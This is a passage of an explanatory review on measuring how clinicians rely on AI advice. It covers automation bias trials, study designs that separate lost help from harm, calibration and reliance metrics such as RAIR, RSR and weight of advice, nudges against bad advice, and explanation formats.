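With AICare, clinicians' average confidence rose from 3.29 to 3.71 on a five-point scale (*p* = 0.018), and their NASA-TLX workload score fell from 47.5 to 41.6 (*p* = 0.023). Chance is an unlikely explanation for either result. Accuracy rose from 62.5% to 72.5%, or from 25 to 29 correct answers out of 40, but this could easily be chance (*p* = 0.619). The comparison covered only eight clinicians at one hospital.

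The five senior clinicians in that group got 20 of 25 right with AICare and 14 of 25 without it. The three juniors got 9 of 15 right with it and 11 of 15 without. Neither difference was significant. But average confidence across all seven juniors in the study rose from 3.00 to 3.69 (also not quite significant), and it would be dangerous if the tool made less experienced clinicians more confident but less accurate. A larger study should test this before a hospital relies on the tool to support its trainees.

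Screen recordings of 12 clinicians suggest a possible reason. Seniors inspected points on the risk curve more than three times as often as juniors, and compared past trends with current results more often. With AICare, seniors took slightly longer per case, while juniors took about a third less time. Zhu and colleagues think seniors were testing the AI's reasoning while juniors used it to organise their own. Only three of the 12 clinicians were juniors, so this is a hypothesis to test on more people.

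The recordings also show why a fall in workload is hard to interpret. A clinician may find a case less demanding because the tool has done the tedious work of putting old results in order, which a hospital would want, or because she has stopped checking them, which is automation bias. Either would lower her NASA-TLX score. To tell them apart, researchers need the logs of what she checked and her results on cases where the AI was wrong.

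The paper's subtitle calls this a "real-world user study". The hospitals use the system and the cases came from real patients, but clinicians worked through the cases in a quiet office with a researcher, so the study couldn't capture interruptions or effects on anyone else's work.

### What realism costs

Sivaraman and colleagues are right that an experiment with tidy cases can miss things that determine whether a tool helps. A test on good photographs would not have predicted the extra journeys in Thailand. But researchers needed eight months of visits to learn about 11 clinics, and clinics in another country might have different cameras, lighting and referral rules. Sivaraman and colleagues also say that results for an AI in one role may not apply to another role. A hospital that changes when an alert appears may therefore have to repeat part of the test.

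A bigger difficulty is that realistic studies may contain too few AI errors to judge safety. To have an 80% chance of detecting a large effect, such as wrong advice lowering clinicians' accuracy from 60% to 40%, researchers need about 95 wrong-advice cases with the AI's output visible and another 95 with it hidden. That requires about 3,800 patients, each with a reference standard, if the tool is wrong for about 5% of them, and 19,000 if it is wrong for about 1%. The copilot study reached 98 wrong-advice cases in only 260 consultations because the researchers had chosen very hard cases.

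Morey, Rayo and Woods avoid this problem by choosing cases on which the AI fails. Researchers can do that with old cases or simulated patients, but they can't deliberately give a doctor bad advice about a current patient. So studies done during real care are the least able to show how clinicians respond to rare, serious errors, which may be what a hospital most needs to know.

Measuring many outcomes also makes it easier to find an apparent benefit by chance. If a tool has no effect and researchers test 20 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% level, the chance that at least one looks significant is 64%. It is reasonable to think AI may have unexpected value, but people could use that idea to defend almost any disappointing tool. Researchers should therefore choose their main outcomes in advance and treat any unexpected benefit as a hypothesis to test in the next study.

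A tool can also fit the work too well. An alert that arrives at the right moment and takes one click to accept may score well on time, workload and satisfaction, but the same convenience may lead clinicians to hardly check it. In the copilot study, doctors rated the AI's usefulness at 4.4 out of 5 and their satisfaction at 4.5, despite possible over-reliance. Good workflow fit makes clinicians more likely to use a tool, so it increases the harm from bad advice as well as the benefit from good advice.

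Sivaraman and colleagues would keep measures of trust and reliance but make the tests more lifelike, for instance by having radiologists write a diagnosis in their own words, as they would for a patient, instead of clicking to accept the AI's. Such tests would cost far less than months of fieldwork and would detect partial reliance. Trials that follow patients' health could then show whether the changes in clinicians' work benefit patients.

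Observing real work also can't show what a doctor would have decided without the AI. When a doctor on a ward agrees with a wrong recommendation, an observer can record the time, the clicks and the reason she gives, but can't tell whether the recommendation changed her decision. The copilot researchers could find this out only because they controlled the setting.

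## Which comparison shows that the AI caused the error

Qazi and colleagues also controlled what doctors saw in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave 44 physicians ChatGPT suggestions for six cases, and for one group they planted errors in three of those cases. Wrong advice clearly lowered the physicians' scores compared with correct advice. Because the trial had no group without AI, it is less clear how much of the drop was harm from wrong advice and how much was the loss of help from correct advice.

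### The trial in Pakistan

Each physician had 75 minutes and could use ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as the usual reference sources. The two groups had 22 physicians each.

*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one planted error. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that got worse during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The altered advice suggested ALS, a fatal nerve disease, and cited a test of her muscles' electrical activity that wasn't in the case.

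Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group they came from:

| Outcome | Error-free advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

(The adjusted differences come from a statistical model, so they don't match simple subtraction.)

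Both differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. But a physician may score lower with flawed advice either because she lacked the help that good advice would have given her or because the flawed advice led her to abandon a correct answer she would have given alone. Only the second leaves her patient worse off than if she had worked without the AI.

The 14-point difference is an average over six cases, and both groups had sound advice on three of them. If the groups did equally well on those three, the difference on the other three, where one group had flawed advice, must have averaged about 28 points. If all six cases were also about equally hard, physicians with flawed advice scored about 57% on those other three, compared with 85% for physicians with sound advice.

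The trial's results don't show how many of the 28 points are lost help and how many are harm. If the same physicians would have scored 75% without AI, 10 points are lost help and 18 are harm. If they would have scored 60%, 25 points are lost help and only 3 are harm.

The lost help may have been large, because all of these physicians had training in AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that language models help physicians more when the physicians have had such training.

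The trial may also understate how much bad advice affects a physician who reads it, because consulting the AI was voluntary. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted it. If the errors had no effect on the others, the difference on the flawed cases among those who consulted it would be about 28 / 0.7 = 40 points. A hospital may care more about the 28-point difference, since its own doctors will also sometimes ignore the tool.

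### Studies that include clinicians without AI

Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment leaves the same question open, but a 2023 trial led by Sarah Jabbour measured clinicians' accuracy without AI. In that trial, 457 clinicians in 13 US states assessed cases of acute respiratory failure. Bihorac reports that their accuracy fell 11.3 points below their unaided baseline when they saw systematically biased AI predictions. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the accuracy with biased predictions as 61.7%, which puts the baseline at 73%. The whole fall is harm, because the clinicians did better without AI. Adding explanations to the biased predictions raised accuracy only to 63.9%, a gain that could easily be chance.

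*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals with a similar result. Correct advice made an accurate decision much more likely, and wrong advice reduced accuracy significantly below baseline. Given these results, wrong advice probably harmed the decisions of Qazi and colleagues' physicians at least somewhat, but we don't know how much of the 14-point difference it explains.

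Comparison with an unaided group can also make an AI look better. Bihorac describes a preprint by Fan and colleagues about fourth-year medical students in China. One AI gave answers on request, and another only asked students to explain their reasoning. A week after the researchers withdrew both tools, 24.6% of students who had started with the questioning AI correctly diagnosed a difficult case, compared with 14.4% of those who could ask for answers from the start and 9% of those who had worked without AI. Without the unaided group, a reader might conclude that getting answers from AI had damaged the students' learning. The test was a single case, so the exact figures don't mean much.

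### Would a colleague's mistake have done the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, whose four-zone framework divides work between clinician and AI, object to calling this kind of result automation bias, because wrong information from a colleague also misleads doctors. If a doctor would have followed the same bad suggestion from a colleague, the fact that it came from a machine doesn't explain the error.

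*Trust or Verify?* (2025) aimed to measure "the extent and patterns of automation bias", according to its protocol. To show that physicians made errors because the advice was automated, the trial would also have needed to give some of them the same wrong advice from a source that wasn't automated.

The objection is much weaker as a defence of the AI. A patient whose doctor drops the right diagnosis is harmed whether or not a colleague could have caused the same mistake. The doctor might not have asked a colleague about that patient, while an AI can offer an opinion on every patient. Part of the dispute is also about the definition of automation bias. On the usual definition, a physician who accepts the AI's suggestion of ALS despite the antibodies has shown automation bias, even if she would defer just as readily to a person.

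There are also reasons to think AI advice might be worse than a colleague's. Bihorac points out that when a resident proposes ALS, a senior doctor can ask which finding suggested it and what the resident makes of the drooping eyelids. A doctor can ask a chatbot the same questions, but it may answer with another invented test. Sánchez mentions the worry that fluent, confident language makes people more likely to accept a language model's errors, but adds that none of the studies in that review tested this directly.

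### Four conditions that separate the effects

An experiment could settle most of this by giving clinicians the same cases under four conditions. The scores here are imaginary, chosen to reproduce the 28-point gap:

| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| No advice | 75% |
| Right advice from the AI | 88% |
| Wrong advice from the AI | 60% |
| The same wrong advice, labelled as a colleague's | 62% |

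The gap between right and wrong AI advice splits into lost help and harm:

$$\underbrace{88-60}_{28}=\underbrace{(88-75)}_{\text{lost help: }13}+\underbrace{(75-60)}_{\text{harm: }15}$$

The colleague's label then splits the harm into the part that any source would cause and the part that depends on believing the advice came from an AI:

$$\underbrace{75-60}_{15}=\underbrace{(75-62)}_{\text{any source: }13}+\underbrace{(62-60)}_{\text{specific to AI: }2}$$

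Doctors in this experiment were 15 points less accurate than they would have been alone. A newspaper could report that "AI errors cut doctors' accuracy by 28 points", but the other 13 points had nothing to do with AI.

Every case has to appear under every condition. Otherwise the cases with wrong advice might simply be harder, and the AI would get the blame. But a clinician can't judge the same case four times with fresh eyes, so researchers can rotate the conditions across four groups:

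| | Case A | Case B | Case C | Case D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | No advice | Right, AI | Wrong, AI | Wrong, colleague |
| Group 2 | Right, AI | Wrong, AI | Wrong, colleague | No advice |
| Group 3 | Wrong, AI | Wrong, colleague | No advice | Right, AI |
| Group 4 | Wrong, colleague | No advice | Right, AI | Wrong, AI |

Each clinician works under all four conditions in this arrangement, so no condition gains an advantage from having better doctors. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), which reports the benchmark of requests for specialist advice, also includes a similar crossover study, in which 101 US physicians worked both with AI and with conventional resources. The analysis accounted for differences in physicians' ability and in the difficulty of cases.

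In a rotating design, a clinician who spots an absurd error may distrust the next suggestion, even if it is sound. This may be a small problem, because *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* describes an experiment in which the order of correct and incorrect diagnostic suggestions did not affect whether physicians accepted later ones. Researchers should still vary the order of the cases, because one experiment is limited evidence.

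Treatment decisions are harder to score than diagnoses because several plans may be reasonable. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), an experiment with critical care physicians, handles this by placing the possible treatments on a grid. The researchers count how often physicians who saw AI advice, and those who didn't, chose a treatment the AI mentioned, one next to it on the grid, or something else. This method could detect AI influence on clinicians like those in Sivaraman and colleagues' study who negotiated with the AI and ended up with a third plan.

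### When only the label changes

Researchers have already made the comparison that Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's objection calls for, between advice labelled as an AI's and advice labelled as a colleague's. In *Do as AI say*, physicians read chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it inaccurate. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as an AI's. Inaccurate advice made diagnoses significantly worse whichever label it carried. Radiologists rated advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI, but this apparently did little to protect them from inaccurate advice. Physicians with less expertise in reading X-rays did not rate the AI-labelled advice lower.

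This supports the objection, with the reservation that a comparison of accurate with inaccurate advice again mixes lost help with harm.

A newer study gives similar evidence. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomised experiment made public in October 2026. Internal medicine faculty judged consultation advice that they believed came from either an AI or a human specialist. They rated the two equally highly and adopted their recommendations at nearly identical rates. These physicians seem not to have shared any wariness of AI that older physicians had. But equal adoption is only reassuring if the advice is good. To show that an AI's errors are no more dangerous than a specialist's, the adoption rates would have to match specifically when the advice is wrong.

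The label can also matter when the advice is correct. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* tested only correct advice, varying its label and whether it came with marks on the X-ray. Physicians were most accurate when the advice had both marks and an AI label. The four-condition design would miss an effect like this because it doesn't include correct advice from a colleague. Adding that as a fifth condition would show whether the AI label makes physicians follow all advice more readily or only incorrect advice.

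*Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021), a study of advice-taking in general, models people as first deciding whether to use advice at all, and then deciding how far to change their judgement. The source of the advice affected whether people used it, but made little difference to how they used it once they had decided to. An experiment that shows everyone the advice could therefore find no effect of labelling it as AI, even if the same label would change how often doctors open the tool in a hospital. Researchers who make consultation voluntary should record who looked at the advice.

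Small differences between labels also take very large samples to detect. With the imaginary scores, and each answer marked right or wrong, a study would need about 150 independent decisions per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the 15 points of harm, and about 9,300 to have the same chance of detecting the 2 points specific to AI. When a study of ordinary size finds "no difference" between AI and human advice, it usually means only that the difference isn't huge.

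Labeling the same advice as coming from an AI or a colleague changes only what doctors believe about its source. The experiment therefore doesn't test many of the ways a real AI might differ from a real colleague, including its confident prose and the kinds of mistakes it makes. Finding no effect of the label would not show that replacing a colleague with an AI is harmless.

### A nudge against bad advice

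In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a way to reduce any harm that wrong advice does to doctors' decisions. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. This time, both groups saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

One group of physicians saw only the recommendations. The other group also got a two-part nudge. The first part told them how accurate ChatGPT had been on benchmark tests, to give them realistic expectations. The second part rated the accuracy of each recommendation with a red, amber or green traffic light, based on the average output of three language models from different families. Physicians who got the nudge scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

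That is an encouraging result for a cheap safeguard, though the interval allows for a gain too small to matter. The main uncertainty is what the nudge does to correct advice, because a warning light can also frighten a doctor away from a right answer. The 7.6 points average three cases with sound advice and three with errors, and very different effects could produce the same average. These invented splits show what each would mean for a tool that is wrong in 5% of cases:

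| Effect where advice is right | Effect where advice is wrong | Average in the trial | Average if the tool errs in 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| +7.6 | +7.6 | +7.6 | +7.6 |
| 0 | +15.2 | +7.6 | +0.8 |
| −5.0 | +20.2 | +7.6 | −3.7 |

In the bottom row, a nudge that looks excellent in the trial would make doctors less accurate in practice. A hospital might still want it if the errors it prevented were the deadly ones, but to decide, it would need to know how many errors the nudge prevented and how many it caused.

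The planted errors may also make the traffic light look more effective than it is. People inserted them, so three other language models had a good chance of disagreeing with them. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, models trained on similar text may make it too, and the light could be green. It is also debatable whether this was a nudge. The physicians with the traffic light effectively had three more opinions on each case, so they may have done better because they had more information, without thinking harder. A third group with only the benchmark figure would help to separate the effect of more information from that of harder thinking.

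Like the first trial, this one had no group working without AI. It shows that the nudge helped physicians who received flawed advice, but they might have done better still with no advice.

### Which comparison a hospital needs

Each comparison bears on a different decision:

| Comparison | What it measures | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|
| AI available against usual resources | The average effect, including the AI's natural errors | Whether to buy the tool |
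| Wrong AI advice against no advice | Harm from an error | How many errors to tolerate, and where to add safeguards |
| Right AI advice against no advice | Help from a correct answer | Whether the benefit is worth the risk |
| Wrong AI advice against the same advice from a colleague | The part of the harm that depends on the AI label | Which safeguard to try |
| Safeguard against no safeguard, for right and wrong advice separately | Harm prevented and help lost | Whether to keep the safeguard |

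Goh and colleagues made the comparison in the top row in their first trial and found no clear difference. A hospital can use that result to judge whether access to the tool is worth paying for, but not to tell whether the AI had almost no effect, or helped in some cases and did harm in others.

Counting the lost benefit of right advice as harm can also lead a hospital to reject a useful tool. In the imaginary scores, right advice raises accuracy by 13 points and wrong advice lowers it by 15, so the tool improves average accuracy as long as it is wrong less than 13 / (13 + 15) = 46% of the time. Someone who counted the whole 28-point gap between right and wrong advice as harm would wrongly put the limit at 13 / (13 + 28) = 32%. Neither limit accounts for how serious the errors are.

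All 15 points of harm matter to patients, even if a colleague's mistake would have caused most of them, but the split affects how best to reduce the harm. If 13 of the 15 points would follow from anybody's wrong suggestion, then teaching doctors to be wary of AI in particular can't be expected to prevent more than about 2. Changing when advice appears, or having doctors look for evidence against any suggestion, whoever makes it, would make more sense.

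The obvious way to make this comparison is to have doctors record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Bihorac cites an experiment that gives some reason for caution. In it, 48 physicians listened to recorded heart sounds while an AI became steadily less reliable, and recording their own judgement first did not improve their overall accuracy.

Suppose instead that the colleague's wrong advice had left doctors at 73%. Then 13 of the 15 points would depend on the AI label, and it would be worth training doctors about the AI's weaknesses or removing whatever makes it look more authoritative than it is. Some errors need a different remedy. When an AI cites a muscle test that nobody performed, the developer can catch the mistake before any doctor sees it by checking each test the AI mentions against the patient's record.

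## How to measure whether trust is calibrated

A hospital that trains doctors about an AI tool's weaknesses will want to know whether their trust in it has become better calibrated. Asking doctors how much they trust the tool can show this only if the hospital compares their answers with the tool's reliability, case by case.

Suppose a tool is right three times out of four, and two nurses rate their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7. One nurse gives every recommendation a 5, while the other gives the right ones a 6 and the wrong ones a 2. Both average 5, but only the second nurse can tell which recommendations to doubt.

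In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, clinicians accepted half of the AI's wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the right ones. Yet their trust was partly calibrated, because it was about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale when the AI was wrong. One of the three questions used to score trust even asked how likely they were to act on the recommendation, and they answered it just after choosing to accept or reject the recommendation.

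Asking for a probability is a little better, because researchers can check it directly. If a doctor is 90% sure of each of 100 recommendations and 90 turn out to be right, her stated trust matches the tool's overall reliability. But she could get this result with no idea which ten were wrong.

### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

A nurse may distrust a sepsis alert but follow it because hospital policy requires it, and a doctor may trust a tool that she never opens. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) therefore distinguishes both trust and reliance from appropriate reliance, which means following a tool when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

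They reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance and found that researchers count it differently. Ten studies mainly compared people's final decisions with the AI's advice. Another ten also considered what people had decided before they saw the advice. (The other two classified the AI's influence as beneficial or harmful.)

Looking only at final decisions can overstate over-reliance. In the invented test of 200 cases, clinicians gave the tool's wrong answer as their final decision in 15 of the 20 wrong-advice cases. A researcher who looked only at final decisions would count all 15 as over-reliance. But in 8 of them the clinicians had made the same mistake before they saw the tool's answer, so the tool changed their minds in only 7.

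In 20 of the 22 studies the participants were novices, mostly online crowdworkers. The methods are therefore better established than any conclusion about clinicians.

### Good advice taken and bad advice resisted

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance from a case where the person's first judgement and the AI's advice agree. That leaves the disagreements. Raees and Papangelis trace two ratios for these cases to a 2023 paper by Schemmer and colleagues. Relative AI reliance is the share of helpful advice that people take:

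$$\text{RAIR}=\frac{\text{switched to the right advice}}{\text{clinician wrong at first, tool right}}=\frac{30}{42}=0.71$$

Relative self-reliance is the share of harmful advice that they resist:

$$\text{RSR}=\frac{\text{kept the right answer}}{\text{clinician right at first, tool wrong}}=\frac{5}{12}=0.42$$

The numbers come from the 200-case test. A hospital needs to measure both relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR), because either is easy to raise alone. Clinicians who always switch to the tool's answer score 1 on RAIR and 0 on RSR, while those who never switch score 0 on RAIR and 1 on RSR.

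If clinicians switched at random, the two ratios would add up to about 1, however often they switched. This gives a simple check on whether they can tell good advice from bad:

$$\text{RAIR}+\text{RSR}-1=0.71+0.42-1=0.13$$

Clinicians switched for 71% of the right advice and 58% of the wrong advice. This difference is weak evidence of calibration and could easily be due to chance, because the RSR is based on only 12 cases. To estimate the RSR to within 10 percentage points, researchers need about 96 cases in which the clinician is right and the tool is wrong. At the rate in this example, they would have to test about 1,600 cases to get that many.

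The 46 physicians in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) did better. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% without a language model to 82.6% with one. They took 64.3% of the helpful advice and resisted 64.6% of the harmful advice, so the same check gives 0.29. They could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they still gave up about a third of the right answers that the model contradicted.

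Both ratios also count decisions that clinicians changed only because they looked at the case a second time, so a careful study needs a comparison group that reconsiders without the AI's advice.

Mistakes in the reference standard also distort the results. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), 51 people each read 27 medical images with AI help, and the researchers checked the original answers against an independent radiologist standard. Correcting the answers for five images changed the category of 152 of the 1,377 judgements. Of these, 101 changed from over-reliance on the AI to correct agreement with it, and 51 changed the other way.

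### Weight of advice

A risk score gives clinicians a number instead of a yes or no, and they can move part of the way towards it. Weight of advice measures how far they move:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{advice}-\text{first estimate}}$$

Suppose a doctor puts a patient's risk of sepsis at 20%, sees that the tool puts it at 60%, and settles on 50%. Her weight of advice is (50 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 0.75. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the tool, and 1 means that she adopted its estimate. (Raees and Papangelis's appendix prints the fraction upside down, which would give 1.33.)

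A weight of 0.75 doesn't show whether she was wise to move so far toward the tool's estimate. To measure calibration, researchers have to compare the average weight she gives the tool in cases where its estimate was better than her first one with the average in cases where it was worse. If both averages are 0.75, her trust isn't calibrated, even if 0.75 is a sensible average overall.

The measure behaves badly when the doctor and the tool nearly agree. If she starts at 58%, sees 60% and ends at 62%, her weight is 2, although she moved by only four points. It is tempting to treat anything above 1 as an error, but sometimes it is the right response. Suppose half of all patients like this one have a disease. The doctor's examination alone justifies a probability of 70%, and the AI's reading of a scan she hasn't seen justifies 80%. If the examination and the scan are independent evidence, the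 odds multiply:

$$\frac{0.7}{0.3}\times\frac{0.8}{0.2}\approx 9.3$$

That is a probability of about 90%, so she should move from 70% past the AI's 80%, which is a weight of 2.

It also helps to know how much weight doctors give to evidence they already use. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, asked 372 Danish primary care physicians to judge written cases of possible urinary tract infection before and after seeing a diagnostic signal. The signal was labelled as an AI prediction for some physicians and as the result of a dipstick, a common urine test, for others. Its accuracy was the same for both groups, so any difference in how much they changed their judgments would have to come from the label.

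### Comparing clinicians with an ideal user

The two reliance ratios depend on hindsight, so a doctor who accepts advice that had a 95% chance of being right looks over-reliant if it happens to be wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead compares people with an ideal user who has the same information. The ideal user knows how often the person and the AI are right in each situation, and picks whichever answer is more likely to be right.

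Suppose the 200 cases are images, and clinicians can see that some of them are blurred. The 54 disagreements divide like this:

| Disagreements | Tool right | Clinician right |
|---|---|---|
| 40 clear images | 38 | 2 |
| 14 blurred images | 4 | 10 |

The ideal user follows the tool on clear images and the clinician on blurred ones, and gets 48 of the 54 cases right. Adding the 138 cases where both were right makes 186 out of 200. Even this user has a RAIR of 38/42 = 0.90 and an RSR of 10/12 = 0.83, so real clinicians can't fairly be expected to score 1 on both.

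The clinicians got 173 decisions right, 13 fewer than the ideal user. They followed the tool in 37 disagreements, while the ideal user followed it in 40. We can measure the effect of that difference by limiting the ideal user to 37 as well. She then has to reject the tool's advice on three clear images. Each rejection lowers her expected number of correct decisions by 0.9 (95% minus 5%), so she averages 183.3.

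| Who decides | Correct out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Better of tool and clinicians alone (*R*₀) | 180 |
| Ideal user (*R*) | 186 |
| Ideal user who follows the tool 37 times (*R*<sub>m</sub>) | 183.3 |
| The clinicians (*B*) | 173 |

The clinicians therefore lost 2.7 decisions by following the tool too seldom and 10.3 by following it on the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues call these reliance loss and discrimination loss, and divide each by the most that teamwork could have added to the better of the two alone:

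$$\text{reliance loss}=\frac{R-R_m}{R-R_0}=\frac{2.7}{6}=0.45$$

$$\text{discrimination loss}=\frac{R_m-B}{R-R_0}=\frac{10.3}{6}=1.72$$

Telling these clinicians to trust the tool more would do little good. They need to learn that it is unreliable on blurred images.

The same calculation works if errors are weighted by severity instead of counted equally. Somebody has to choose the weights, though, and a different choice can change what the ideal user would do.

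Guo and colleagues reanalysed three experiments, none of them with clinicians. In one, people answered law school admission questions with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow it too often, but that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was much better than the participants. Even an ideal user would have gained little by combining their opinions with the AI's, so the experiment could hardly have shown good teamwork, whatever the participants did.

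The ideal user's performance is hard to calculate when every scan or patient history is different. Guo and colleagues use a high estimate, which in effect gives the ideal user hindsight, and a low one, which groups similar cases together. In a small clinical study, these estimates could be too far apart to be useful. The method also assumes that people choose either their own answer or the AI's, so it doesn't suit intensive-care clinicians who weigh the AI's treatment plan against their own and settle on a third.

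In a later paper, *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) apply the idea before anyone has used the tool. They calculate how much an ideal user would gain from adding the AI's output to the decisions people already make, and demonstrate the method on chest X-rays. A hospital could do this with stored records. If the gain is close to zero, better calibrated trust won't make the tool useful.

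### Does recording a first judgement change the second?

Researchers who use these measures usually record what people think before showing them the advice, as in 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review. But a doctor who has just written "no cancer" may have looked at the image more carefully than usual, or may feel she has to defend her answer.

In the third experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, online participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again, and some had to make a prediction before they saw the AI's. Those who judged first relied on the AI at closer to the ideal rate, but they were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it. A study that asks for a first judgement may therefore make clinicians look better calibrated overall than they would be in everyday practice.

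One part of the Collab-CXR dataset avoids the problem, because each radiologist in it read each image only once. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) describes this part, in which 159 radiologists each gave probabilities for 60 chest X-rays, some with AI and some without. For the same X-ray, some radiologists had AI and others didn't, so researchers can compare the two groups' average probabilities. But they can't tell which radiologists changed their minds, so they can't calculate the reliance ratios for individuals.

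A hospital could combine the two designs by asking a random half of its clinicians to make a judgement before seeing the tool's output. If both halves follow the tool about equally often and make equally accurate final decisions, the ratios from the half who judged first probably apply to normal use.

### Can physicians learn that the AI is wrong?

Trust can't stay calibrated unless it changes when results contradict the tool. Psychologists have long studied a similar problem with contingency-learning experiments. A participant sees a series of cases in which a possible cause is present or absent, and finds out each time whether an outcome followed. The participant then estimates how strongly the cause produces the outcome. For a drug, the correct answer is

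$$\Delta P=P(\text{recovery}\mid\text{drug})-P(\text{recovery}\mid\text{no drug})$$

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) used this method with 223 physicians in two experiments. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician chose whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

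The labels gave no useful information. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label, so the drug's true effectiveness was 50 percentage points. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so its true effectiveness was zero.

| Drug and AI label | Share of patients treated | Judged effectiveness, 0 to 100 | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
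| Effective drug, high sensitivity | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Effective drug, low sensitivity | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug, high sensitivity | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless drug, low sensitivity | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians treated fewer patients with the low-sensitivity label and, after seeing all 60 outcomes, still thought the drug worked less well for those patients. In the first experiment, they therefore withheld an effective drug from many patients who would have benefited.

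After the first experiment, the physicians rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average. Neither these ratings nor their general attitudes to AI predicted how often they gave the drug, so a hospital couldn't have used this questionnaire alone to identify who was following the labels.

The physicians' own choices may have made the AI look right. In the first experiment, they treated about 27 of the 30 high-sensitivity patients and 17 of the 30 low-sensitivity ones. At the programmed recovery rates, about 19 patients in the first group and 14 in the second would recover. Physicians who noticed only the number of recoveries would think the AI's label was accurate, even though the difference came from their decisions to treat.

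Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that their results may reflect sensible deference to the AI rather than bias. The physicians knew nothing about the disease and had no reason to think that the AI was untested. The evidence against the labels in the first experiment was also fairly weak. With 27 and 17 treated patients, chance can make the recovery rates differ by about 28 percentage points in either direction, so a physician who initially believed the AI could reasonably have kept some of that belief. Chance does much less to justify the physicians' scores in the second experiment, where they gave a useless drug averages of 68 and 47.

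The experiments don't show that a label from an AI is worse than one from another source. All the labels came from an AI, and the same team had already found this pattern in members of the public when it didn't attribute the classification to AI.

To adapt the method for a safety test, researchers could give the tool a fault that clinicians could learn to recognize. The task in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* is a good model. Its fictitious AI was right about 50 of 60 tissue samples but always wrong about the ten with one mix of dark and light cells. Calibrated users would stop following the AI on samples with that mix and keep following it on the rest. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, an experiment with 175 students on a similar task, a warning reduced how much participants adopted the AI's bias.

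Such a test should also give clinicians feedback that is as late and incomplete as the feedback they get at work. A radiologist who misses a cancer on a mammogram may not find out for years, if ever.

### Do explanations help doctors reject bad advice?

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested three formats of GPT-4's output on 101 US radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a New England Journal of Medicine image quiz, either alone or with one of the formats:

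| What radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over no AI, in points (95% interval) | Gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25% to 31% |
| Five diagnoses, ranked | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

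(The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was also wrong.)

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. The last column gives little support for this, because radiologists who saw the model's reasoning repeated its wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only its answer. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, so the radiologists who saw its reasoning got better advice.

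The researchers checked this by keeping only the cases on which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. Accuracy on these cases was 94.0% with the reasoning, 95.8% with the ranked list and 89.6% with the single diagnosis, and the reasoning had no significant advantage. They argue that this check discards the cases where the AI's help mattered most. Another of their analyses, which adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, still favoured the reasoning. The best format is therefore uncertain.

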